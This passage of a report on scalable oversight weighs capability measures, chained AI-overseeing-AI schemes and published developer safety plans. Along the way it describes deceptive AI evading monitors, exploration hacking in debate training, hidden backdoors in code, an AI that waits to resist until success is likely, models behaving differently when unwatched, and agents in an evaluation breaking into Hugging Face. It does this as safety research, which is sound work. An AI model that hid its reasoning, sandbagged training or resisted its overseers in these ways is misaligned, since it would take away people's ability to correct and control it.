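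The argument is convincing for peak-human systems, whose work a good specialist can follow. However, developers have to set the budget for each action before they know which one is dangerous, and a deceptive system could make a dangerous action look routine. More time also doesn't solve every problem. One commenter on the post cites obfuscated arguments, in which a false step can stay hidden however long the judge reads, as a problem that isn't purely quantitative. The same commenter calls the 2023 debate protocols the purest quantitative case.

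### Measuring ability above the best people

Hours of review are a useful unit only while people can complete the review. Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* uses chess to illustrate what happens after that. In 1970, grandmasters could have graded a program's moves, and for decades their grades would have ranked programs correctly. By the late 1990s, this would have stopped working because the moves grandmasters preferred weren't always the ones that won. Even a grandmaster who played against a program couldn't necessarily tell whether it was slightly or far better than they were. But chess programs can play each other, and the results rank them however strong they become.

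Most work has no such contest. Suppose doctors found cancer in 50 of 1,000 scans, and researchers use the doctors' findings as the answer key. One AI flags exactly those 50 scans and gets a perfect score. A better AI flags the same 50 and ten more with early tumours that no doctor can see yet. Those ten count as mistakes under the answer key, so the better AI gets a lower score. Researchers could correct the key by checking on those ten patients a year later, but Manheim doubts anyone would bother.

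Treatment is harder still, because if doctors reject an AI's unusual prescription that looks wrong to them, nobody finds out whether it would have worked. And if a test has a maximum score that both the best people and the AI reach, it can't show how far apart they are.

### What a 400-point gap means

Chess players measure distance in Elo ratings. If one side's rating is D points below its opponent's, its expected score is

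1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

When draws are impossible, this is simply its chance of winning.

| Rating deficit | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |
| 1,200 | 0.1% |

In the Elo rating system, every 400-point increase multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. As *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) explains, Elo is a logarithmic scale of playing strength, and adding the same number to everyone's rating changes no prediction. The scale therefore has no natural zero or built-in mark for human ability, and people get a rating only by playing.

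*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) also illustrates the number using repeated attempts. A system that makes ten independent attempts at a task and submits the best one gains exactly 400 points over an identical system that makes one attempt, because the single attempt has a 1 in 11 chance (9%) of being the best of all 11. A 400-point gap can therefore separate two very different systems, or two identical systems when one gets ten attempts and the other gets one. An overseer could close the gap by making ten attempts too, provided something can pick out the best.

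Large gaps are hard to measure directly. A side 800 points behind scores about once in 100 games, and a side 1,200 points behind about once in 1,000, so 100 games aren't enough to tell the two gaps apart reliably. It is easier to have players of similar strength play each other and add up the differences, but the total is meaningful only if the same ability decides the games at every level.

The attack on the Go program KataGo shows how measuring ability as a distance can fail. The attacker's 97% win rate would put it about 600 rating points above KataGo, which outranks every human player, yet amateurs could beat the attacker. No set of ratings fits these results, because the attacker would have to rank above KataGo, KataGo above the amateurs, and the amateurs above the attacker. An overseer can therefore be far behind a system on average and still know a way to beat it, or be close behind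 and unable to counter a particular trick.

### Log-perplexity as a measure of ability

Log-perplexity doesn't require opponents. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains log-perplexity through surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, a token given a one-in-two chance has a surprisal of 1, and a token given a one-in-eight chance has a surprisal of 3. Log-perplexity is the average surprisal over a text, so a lower figure means better prediction.

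Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) as a measure that AI companies could share and use in safety standards. The post gave OpenAI's figures for its own models:

| Model | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| A model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 |

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. If the figures are natural logarithms per token, a common convention, the typical probability a model assigned to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the mathematical model. Nobody could have predicted "groundbreaking mathematics" from that last increase. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one on Earth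 had predicted which abilities would appear at which points on the scale.

Mowshowitz supports publishing the figures but points out that they measure only pretraining. They show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and from teaching models to reason before they answer. They show a huge leap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

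Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress log-perplexity does not capture. He studied 19 reasoning models whose developers had published the trained parameters, and scored them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI's overall measure of language model ability. Among models with the same log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress (52%, with a margin from 35% to 75%) would have continued without any improvement in log-perplexity. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

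Scores are also hard to compare between developers, who divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, both of which affect the score. A company could even make its score worse on purpose. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is. Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. One version of this criticism is that the curve depends on testing with computer code. Ivanov's results weaken that version, because his own estimate hardly changed when he used web text or other material instead.

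The scale's main problem for oversight is that it doesn't show where humans fall on it. Researchers could ask a surgeon to guess the next word in a text, but the score would measure a skill that surgeons don't use when they check an AI's diagnosis. By OpenAI's figures, the mathematical model is nearly twice as far from GPT-4 as GPT-4 is from GPT-3.5, but the figures include no distance from any of these models to a human overseer.

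### How quickly oversight fails as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of distance with four games in which an overseer tries to thwart an opponent. In Mafia, five villagers discuss and vote to find the one player secretly working against them. In Debate, a judge picks between two AI debaters with assigned sides. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malfunction in a program and another decides whether anyone has tampered with it. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays the company's monitor, and a third narrates and decides who won.

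Engels and colleagues gave each language model a rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. They compared both ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

| Game | Opponents with higher general ratings | Overseers with higher general ratings | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
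| Mafia | Do better | Do better, by a larger margin | 13.5% |
| Debate | Do about the same | Do better | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Do much better | Do slightly better | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Do about the same | Do better | 9.4% |

A judge who flips a coin picks the right side in half of all debates, so the figure for Debate is barely better than chance. The estimates fall further as the gap grows, although in Debate they level off at about 50%.

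A 400-point gap in general ability can become a larger or smaller gap in the oversight game. Suppose an overseer and its opponent are evenly matched when their general ratings are equal. If each extra general point gives the opponent one point in the game, a 400-point general lead leaves the overseer with a 9% chance of winning. That chance is 36% if each extra point gives only a quarter of a point in the game, and 1% if it gives two. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend starting from a task that favours the overseer and designing oversight so that extra intelligence helps the overseer a lot and the opponent very little. Both matter, because stronger opponents gained little in Wargames and oversight still had the lowest estimated success there.

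These percentages are rough. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a maximum gap of 274 points, so the 400-point figures are extrapolations. The opponents deceived because they were instructed to, and role-playing an escape is quite different from escaping. In Backdoor Code, stronger models were better at producing a hidden malfunction that worked, but their working malfunctions were no more likely to fool the overseer than those of weaker models. The overseer's falling success rate in that game is therefore weak evidence that smarter systems deceive more subtly.

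The general ratings come from people's votes, so they have the same weakness as grandmasters' grades of chess moves. If two models both give answers that voters can't fault, their ratings may be close even when one is far more capable.

### Crossing the gap in small steps

Engels and colleagues also analysed what they call nested scalable oversight, in which people use a weak AI they trust to oversee a slightly stronger one. If this succeeds, the stronger AI becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. The estimates in the table already assume the best number of steps for each game.

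A chain succeeds only if every handover does, so if the handovers are independent, the chain's chance of success is the product of theirs. Ten handovers that each succeed 95% of the time all succeed about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.599), and twenty all succeed about 36% of the time. For a ten-step chain to succeed 99% of the time, each handover would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

Shorter steps make each handover easier but add more chances to fail. In the simplest version of the model, overseers and opponents both gain one point in the game for every point of general ability. The benefit of a chain then depends on how well an overseer does against a system of its own level. Their formula gives these chances of crossing a gap of 2,000 points:

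| Overseer's success against an equally able system | One step | Five steps | Ten steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| 91% | 0.01% | 3% | 6% | 4% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 62% | 73% | 70% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 95% | 97% | 97% |

If overseers catch an equally able system 99% of the time, a chain of ten steps raises the chance of success from one in 1,000 to almost three in four. But a chain helps only if overseers already have an advantage over equally able systems. Engels and colleagues prove that when equals are evenly matched, a single step is the best choice, and at this distance it almost always fails. Even overseers that catch an equally able system 91% of the time would lose control in about 94 of 100 chains.

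A company would probably need to repeat the process as its systems improved. If each chain independently has a 1% chance of failing, and one failure means permanent loss of control, the chance of still having control drops to one half after about 69 chains. With a 40% chance of failure per chain, as in the ten-step example, it drops below one half after two. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite an American safety standard for nuclear reactors that limits the chance of core damage to one in 10,000 per year.

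### Shared flaws, checks and sudden jumps

The 60% figure assumes that the ten handovers fail independently. If one shared flaw caused all the failures, so that the handovers either all failed or all succeeded, the chain would succeed 95% of the time. But a shared flaw is harder to notice, because an AI trained by a flawed overseer may inherit the flaw, and tests designed with that overseer's help may miss it. If there is a 10% chance that the whole chain has a flaw that the tests behind the 95% figure couldn't detect, the true chance of success is about 54% rather than 60%.

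Smaller errors can also build up. Each overseer might pass on a slightly distorted version of what people wanted, and after ten handovers the distortion could be serious even if no single handover counted as a failure. Engels and colleagues studied each step separately and acknowledge that links between steps could make errors worse or better.

Checks between steps make the chain much more reliable. If people catch and repair four out of five failed handovers, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and the ten-step chain succeeds 90% of the time. If they can do this only for the first five handovers, because the later systems are too capable for them to check, the chain succeeds 74% of the time.

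The checks must also come from outside the chain. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, a forum post, describes a "chicken-and-egg" problem in arguments for scalable oversight. People need a safe assistant to show that the method works, but need the method to show that the assistant is safe. The post suggests releasing a system only if people judge it safe both with and without AI assistance. This gives some protection against a misleading assistant, but an unaided person who can't follow the work will have to reject it or guess. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proposes making a stronger agent more cautious after each failure to limit how often it causes harm, but somebody has to observe the failures.

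A chain also depends on developers being able to keep the steps small. A 95% success rate means odds of 19 to 1. If one new system turns out 400 points stronger in the game than planned, the odds at that handover fall to 1.9 to 1, a 66% chance of success, and the ten-step chain succeeds 41% of the time. If the system is 800 points stronger than planned, the handover succeeds 16% of the time and the whole chain 10%.

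Such jumps are a realistic possibility. OpenAI's log-perplexity figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell steeply in 2026. In *An alien mind* (2026), Pachocki expected the next few years to bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude". A developer who notices a jump can stop and train intermediate systems to fill the gap. But this takes time, and the developer must be able to detect the jump before the new system is in use. A developer who relied on log-perplexity alone would miss any improvement from later training.

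### From a small gap to a large one

Engels and colleagues' own model gives a reason to be cautious about extending a trend. It assumes that skill at a game rises linearly with general ability, but only between two thresholds. Below the lower one, a player can't really play, and above the upper one, more intelligence doesn't help. They saw this pattern in a simple counting game, where the stronger AI models found the perfect strategy and then stopped improving.

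Both thresholds can make a straight-line forecast of oversight wrong. The forecast will be too pessimistic if the task has a perfect strategy that the overseer also knows, because the opponent's lead then stops mattering. It will be too optimistic if the system's work becomes so unfamiliar that the overseer can't take part in judging it. Tests at small gaps can't show which of these will happen, because they may all fall on the straight part of the curve.

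The kind of advantage an AI has can also change as the gap grows. A lawyer who successfully oversees a slightly better contract-writing AI has shown they can confirm conflicts between clauses. A much better AI might rely on legal concepts that no lawyer has, and the earlier test didn't measure whether the lawyer could judge those.

Expecting oversight to work across a large gap requires a reason to think the size of the gap doesn't matter for the task. Freivalds's test for matrix multiplication provides one, because its error bound holds even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Debate between two AI systems also provides one, as long as the assumptions of its theorems hold. Good results at gaps of 50, 100 and 200 points are encouraging, but they don't provide such a reason.

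### The verdict under each definition

A chain can reach a peak-human system, though it may hardly be needed, because specialists can check every handover, including the last. The main limit is the cost of their time, which Shlegeris describes. Oversight could meet the practical standard if developers spent enough on each important judgement.

An expert-ensemble system could also be overseen in principle, as long as a coordinated team checks the handovers. A single rating could mislead that team, because a new system might be only slightly better in each field but much better at combining them. The developer would therefore have to measure the gap on whole projects. A chain of this kind is promising, but no experiment has tested it.

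For systems that are superhuman in a narrow domain, whether a chain of oversight is sufficient depends on whether results can measure the gap without human judgement. In chess and Go, developers can rate programs that are far stronger than any person, notice a sudden jump in ability and test every step, although a high rating can miss a serious weakness, as it did with KataGo. In mathematics, a proof checker can test results at every step. In law, developers could no longer measure progress beyond about the level of the best lawyers, so a chain that went further would be insufficient.

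Supporters of chains hope to extend oversight to systems that are broadly beyond human ability, and the arithmetic shows that this isn't absurd. But they assume that the gaps stay small, that no flaw runs through the whole chain, and that overseers keep a large advantage over systems of their own level. People couldn't confirm these assumptions for the later steps. Because outside checks are possible only for the early handovers, a chain fails the ideal standard, and nobody has shown that it meets the practical one.

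## What published safety plans assume

AI developers and government institutes have published plans for keeping advanced AI safe, most of which rely on some mix of critique, debate and monitoring by other AI systems. A plan can be sound up to the level of ability it was written for and offer little protection above it. To judge a plan, a reader needs to know which level it covers, what oversight it relies on at that level, and what it proposes for more capable systems.

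### Google DeepMind: 99th-percentile AI and no ceiling

In Google DeepMind's April 2025 plan, Shah and colleagues use the example of an AI system at Level 4 on the scale of Morris and colleagues. Such a system reaches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults in many kinds of non-physical work, which is a little below peak-human. Shah and colleagues leave "novel risks from superintelligence" to future work, along with the risk that a system's goals drift over time.

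Other parts of the plan cover much more capable systems. The plan identifies no fundamental obstacle that would hold AI to human ability, so it treats more powerful systems as a serious possibility. It illustrates the oversight problem with a person trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, a program that beat the world's best Go players. It proposes that copies of the AI point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge, much as in debate, and it expects supervision to get harder as the gap between AI and human ability widens.

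This mismatch is smaller than it looks. The 99th percentile is a minimum, and a system that reaches it on most tasks may be far better than anyone at a few of them. Shah and colleagues add that AI with only human abilities could produce results beyond what people accomplish if it ran at much larger scale and speed. No overseer is in the top 1% of every profession. So even a Level 4 system would do some work that its overseers couldn't judge unaided.

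The plan still doesn't specify how far above Level 4 its methods should work. Shah and colleagues deal with this by assuming what they call approximate continuity, which means that general AI capabilities won't jump by a large amount while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. If that is right, developers can test their methods as capabilities improve and discover which assumptions were wrong. The methods then need to cover only what could plausibly arise "during the next several scales", and developers can extend them later.

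### Does gradual progress close the gap?

Read this way, the plan is consistent. It assumes that AI will surpass human ability, but it covers only the next stage of development and leaves later stages to future revisions. This works only if developers have enough time to revise the plan and notice when an oversight method starts to fail.

Continuity doesn't guarantee developers time to prepare. As Shah and colleagues point out, it ties capabilities to inputs and sets no limit on progress per year. Suppose a developer has prepared for the next three tenfold increases in inputs. It has three years to prepare for what follows if each increase takes a year, but only three months if AI systems take over most of the research and each increase takes a month. Shah and colleagues consider this kind of feedback loop plausible, and their answer is that AI may have to do more of the safety work, which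 someone would then have to check too.

The failure can also be hard to notice. Suppose four successive models each try to get 100 deceptive outputs past their overseers, who catch 90 from the first model, 70 from the second, 40 from the third and 10 from the fourth. Detection gets worse gradually, as the plan assumes. But the developer sees only the outputs that were caught, so the fall from 90 to 10 looks as if the models are becoming more honest. Testing the overseers with deliberately planted flaws would reveal the decline, at least for the kinds of flaw people can devise. Gradual progress therefore helps only if the developer can measure oversight failures without relying on that same oversight.

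Approximate continuity is a sensible basis for deciding what to work on next, but it isn't evidence that debate or critique will work on a much more capable system. Shah and colleagues don't claim that it is, and they call their approach a research agenda with many open problems. For AI beyond about peak-human ability, the plan mainly proposes more research.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Marie Buhl and three colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, outlined one in May 2025 in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Their safety case is for a "slightly superhuman" AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results.

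The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, on tasks that would take people 5 to 15 days. It runs for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre. Questions that involve value judgements are out of bounds. The argument that this arrangement is safe has four steps:

1. Debate training has succeeded, so that neither debater could do much better by playing differently.
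2. Debaters who play this well give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small in use, because the developer keeps training the agent through debates about its answers and actions.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The main threat to the first step is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for detecting exploration hacking, but nobody yet knows how to rule it out.

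In the second step, the developer can't compare the agent's answers with the truth, so Buhl and colleagues use an imagined process as the standard instead. This process, which is far too large to run, would produce every possible argument and counterargument and have simulated human judges decide the end of every branch. The developer must show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process and that the process is mostly right. The debate theorems bear on the first claim. The second depends on human judgements, and Buhl and colleagues expect that getting good ones will be one of the hardest parts.

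They give two examples of how even the imaginary process could go wrong. A good researcher's sense of which project will work comes from long experience and may be impossible to defend step by step, so the process could reject good plans. A debater could also use a term in different senses in different parts of an argument, and judges who see only the ends of branches might not notice.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". Later evidence on its first two steps is mixed. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model through debate in 2026. Its accuracy stayed stable, but they thought debaters would learn to fool the judge unless developers restricted them.

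### Where "slightly superhuman" carries weight

Three steps of the argument depend on the agent being only slightly superhuman. In one, Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent can't manipulate its own training. In another, an AI that imitates human judges decides the debates, and the developer has to show that this AI won't deliberately misrepresent people's views. Buhl and colleagues suggest showing that it isn't capable of doing so, but they don't know whether the argument would hold for sufficiently capable judges.

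The fourth step depends on the agent's ability. Buhl and colleagues treat every remaining error as the most harmful one available, as though a competent saboteur had chosen it. They then ask how many such actions successful sabotage would take. For example, an agent might take 1,000 actions per run, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being bad.

| Bad actions needed for sabotage | Chance in one run | Chance in at least one of 100 runs |
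|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 90,000 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 31% |
| 3 | 8% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 63% | over 99.9% |

The error rate is the same in every row, but a more capable agent could be more dangerous at that rate because it needs fewer bad actions to do the same damage. Buhl and colleagues recognise this problem, noting that continued training might give the agent access to more harmful actions during use. An agent that could coordinate its errors would also break the assumption that errors are independent, which is one reason for resetting the data centre after each run.

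The third step depends just as much on the limited setting, because retraining corrects an error only after the agent has made it. If the worst single action wastes two hours of work and the developer retrains after every 50 actions, at most 100 hours can be lost before a correction. If one action could be catastrophic, the correction comes too late. Buhl and colleagues accept that the third and fourth steps fail in such settings, and that the most dangerous superhuman systems would probably be used in them.

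They hope to extend the argument by holding debates about an action before the agent takes it. They also think early systems could do essential alignment research under the restricted conditions, and that this research would prepare for later systems that need a different argument.

In this report's terms, the agent is superhuman in a narrow domain, but by a small margin. The usual definition of narrow-domain superhuman AI sets no upper limit on that margin, but Buhl and colleagues' argument depends on one. They state the limit more explicitly than most planners do, which makes it easier to see that their argument gives no reason to think oversight would work on a research agent far better than every human researcher.

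### OpenAI: an AI that aligns its successors

In July 2023 OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* that it would try to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". It set aside a fifth of the computing power it had secured and gave itself four years. The plan's ultimate target was AI vastly smarter than people, which OpenAI thought could arrive within ten years, according to PYMNTS's *How AI Firms Plan to Build, Then Control, Superhuman Intelligence* (2023). But people would have to oversee only the first automated researcher, which would have about peak-human ability. Many copies of it would then work out how to align more capable AI.

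OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, but it now has a similar but broader goal. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern" and aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This researcher would improve AI in general as well as work on alignment. In *An alien mind*, Pachocki writes that OpenAI wants to work on alignment with this researcher and find ways to keep people involved. At Google DeepMind, Shah and colleagues regard automation as a way to speed up alignment research rather than as their main aim.

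OpenAI has relied mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring to check how its models generalise what they have learned. A reasoning model writes out its thoughts before it answers, and a human or AI monitor reads them. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish these thoughts, so that training doesn't directly encourage the model to hide anything in them.

An overseer who can't follow a model's proof may still understand a chain of thought in which the model plans to hide a gap in the proof. Chain-of-thought monitoring could therefore work even when the model is much more skilled than the overseer, as long as the model does its important thinking in words and doesn't tailor them to the reader.

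Both conditions are weakening. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on the method less and less, for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they have become much smarter even when they don't write out their thoughts. He hopes to combine the method with monitors that read a model's internal activity, and expects limited confidence in monitoring to hold back AI progress more and more.

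### OpenAI's limit "relative to people"

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed people in ability. *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, calls for these limits to evolve and for developers to have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

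Altman and Brockman warn that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond our understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They therefore don't rely on any present oversight method for a broadly superhuman system, and propose that companies wait to build one.

The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A week earlier, Pachocki had proposed that developers commit to a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. The ability to monitor models is a better basis for a limit than the models' raw ability, because it also reflects what overseers can do.

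Measuring the gap is the weak part of the proposal. OpenAI favours perplexity, supplemented by other tests, but no point on the perplexity scale corresponds to human ability. Perplexity can also mislead when comparing models from different companies. David Manheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, with a total surprisal of 1,170. If one divides the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their surprisal per token, which determines perplexity, is 0.90 and 0.69. The second model would look much more advanced. Measuring surprisal per character would remove this particular distortion.

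The term "people" is also unclear. If the limit loosens as human capabilities grow, it presumably means people with modern tools, including AI assistants. Each better assistant would then raise the permitted level for the next AI. Raising the limit this way is reasonable if people can tell when the assistant is wrong, but otherwise it is circular.

Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. OpenAI was more specific about enforcement in 2023, when its *Governance of superintelligence* called for an international authority to inspect projects above a certain level of capability or resources.

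The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits". That goes too far, because a promise to stop until monitoring reaches a stated milestone would be a limit. But nobody has stated the milestone yet, so nobody could show that a company had broken the promise.

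### Anthropic: a slower pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, calls for companies to slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing, external evaluators inside AI companies and limits on how quickly AI advances. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". These include careful training, research that lets developers look inside models, and a willingness to hold a model back.

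Amodei doesn't name a level of ability at which he expects these methods to stop working, so his optimism about them isn't limited to any of the four definitions. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He doesn't specify what evidence would convince it.

The essay does make concrete commitments. Anthropic is delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable.

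In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach dangerous levels, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days. Amodei presents the wait as an experiment and a first small step, so its length may grow. Its value for oversight depends less on its length than on what people can learn during it. Two weeks is enough to run thousands of tests whose results people can interpret, but even a much longer wait would not be enough if the tests can't reveal the problem.

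### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The evaluation group METR examined this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training.

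METR judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that METR had seen, but that the public version left out, suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence indicated.

Shah and colleagues use the term "inability case" for an argument that a system couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried. In April 2025 they thought such cases might soon stop applying, but METR's judgement suggests that much of the reassurance still came from them 18 months later. An inability case gets weaker as models become more capable, even if the developer's safeguards stay just as good. It also doesn't show whether oversight would work on a model that could cause severe harm.

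In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reaches a compatible view based on the developers' record. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. But he considers even Anthropic's best practice far from adequate for superintelligence, which the company is racing to build.

### The first system able to defeat its overseers

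In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares object to every plan that extends methods from weaker AI systems to stronger ones. They argue that developers can survive their mistakes and learn from them while no system could defeat humanity if it tried. Once a system could, a single serious mistake may leave nobody able to correct it. Developers therefore have to do all their testing before that point, and the first system able to defeat its overseers is also the first real test of whether the methods work on such a system.

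Planners reply that the first system able to win may differ very little from the last one unable to. If methods have worked on a series of gradually improving models, the next model is unlikely to behave completely differently. Planners also expect weaker models to show bad tendencies clumsily and visibly before stronger ones can hide them.

A series of successes is weaker evidence than it seems. If an oversight method had a 26% chance of failing on each model, it would still work on ten models in a row about 5% of the time. At 95% confidence, ten straight successes therefore can't rule out a one-in-four chance of failure on the eleventh model. Thousands of tests on each model narrow this down only if a model that could defeat the method would behave like those that couldn't.

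Imagine an AI that resists its overseers only when it has at least a 90% chance of success. If successive versions have chances of 1%, 10%, 50%, 85% and 92%, the first four cooperate and the fifth doesn't, so its behaviour changes suddenly even though its ability grew gradually. An AI that is honest whatever its chances would produce the same record over the first four versions.

Planners can answer that this much patience is demanding, since each version would have to estimate its chances accurately and never act too soon. The available evidence suggests that current systems aren't so careful. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As planners had predicted, the break-in warned people while they could still respond. But it also supports part of the objection, because the agents' training had shaped their behaviour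 without carrying over reliably to a new situation. Pachocki notes that the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, yet took other actions that went against values they had learned in other settings.

Such warnings may become rarer even if the danger doesn't shrink. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher, argues that models are becoming so aware of their situation that developers are losing the ability to test how models act when they believe nobody is watching. Future tests would then reveal almost nothing new about how models would behave without human constraints. The researcher concludes that slowing down isn't enough by itself, because extra time is of little use if experiments can no longer reveal that behavior.

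The objection shows that success on weaker systems can't establish that the methods will work on the first system able to win, though it doesn't prove that they will fail. Developers would need other evidence of what that system would do with its ability to win. A reliable way to read a model's aims from its internal activity would provide such evidence, but in 2025 Shah and colleagues considered this research too immature for that use.

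### Leaving the hard part to AI researchers

The planners' second reply is that by the time that system exists, many copies of a slightly weaker AI could have done years' worth of alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that an AI capable of solving alignment would already be too capable to trust with it. This is too sweeping as a general rule, since the research includes many tasks of ordinary difficulty. In their safety case, Buhl and colleagues try to show how a company could safely delegate such tasks.

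In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI speeding up the safety research. He doubts that the field is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. America's lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he considers necessary, so he concludes that a slowdown would probably need an international agreement. Amodei places much less weight on such an agreement. Neither has a way to measure how much alignment research remains, so their estimates rest largely on judgement.

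Even with enough time, people still have to decide which of the AI's results to believe. Some are easy to check well. For example, if the AI designs a new monitor, developers can plant sabotage in a project and count how often the monitor finds it. Extending a result to more capable models is harder. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that one of the ideas their AI agents had for weak-to-strong training barely helped a larger model.

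The AI's most important results would be claims about systems that don't exist yet, such as that a monitor will still work on a model far beyond human ability. Developers can test that claim on the next model up, and if progress is gradual, this may be enough to prepare for peak-human systems and perhaps for expert-ensemble ones. For a broadly beyond-human system, they would have to accept the AI's argument without a test, when they are least able to judge it.
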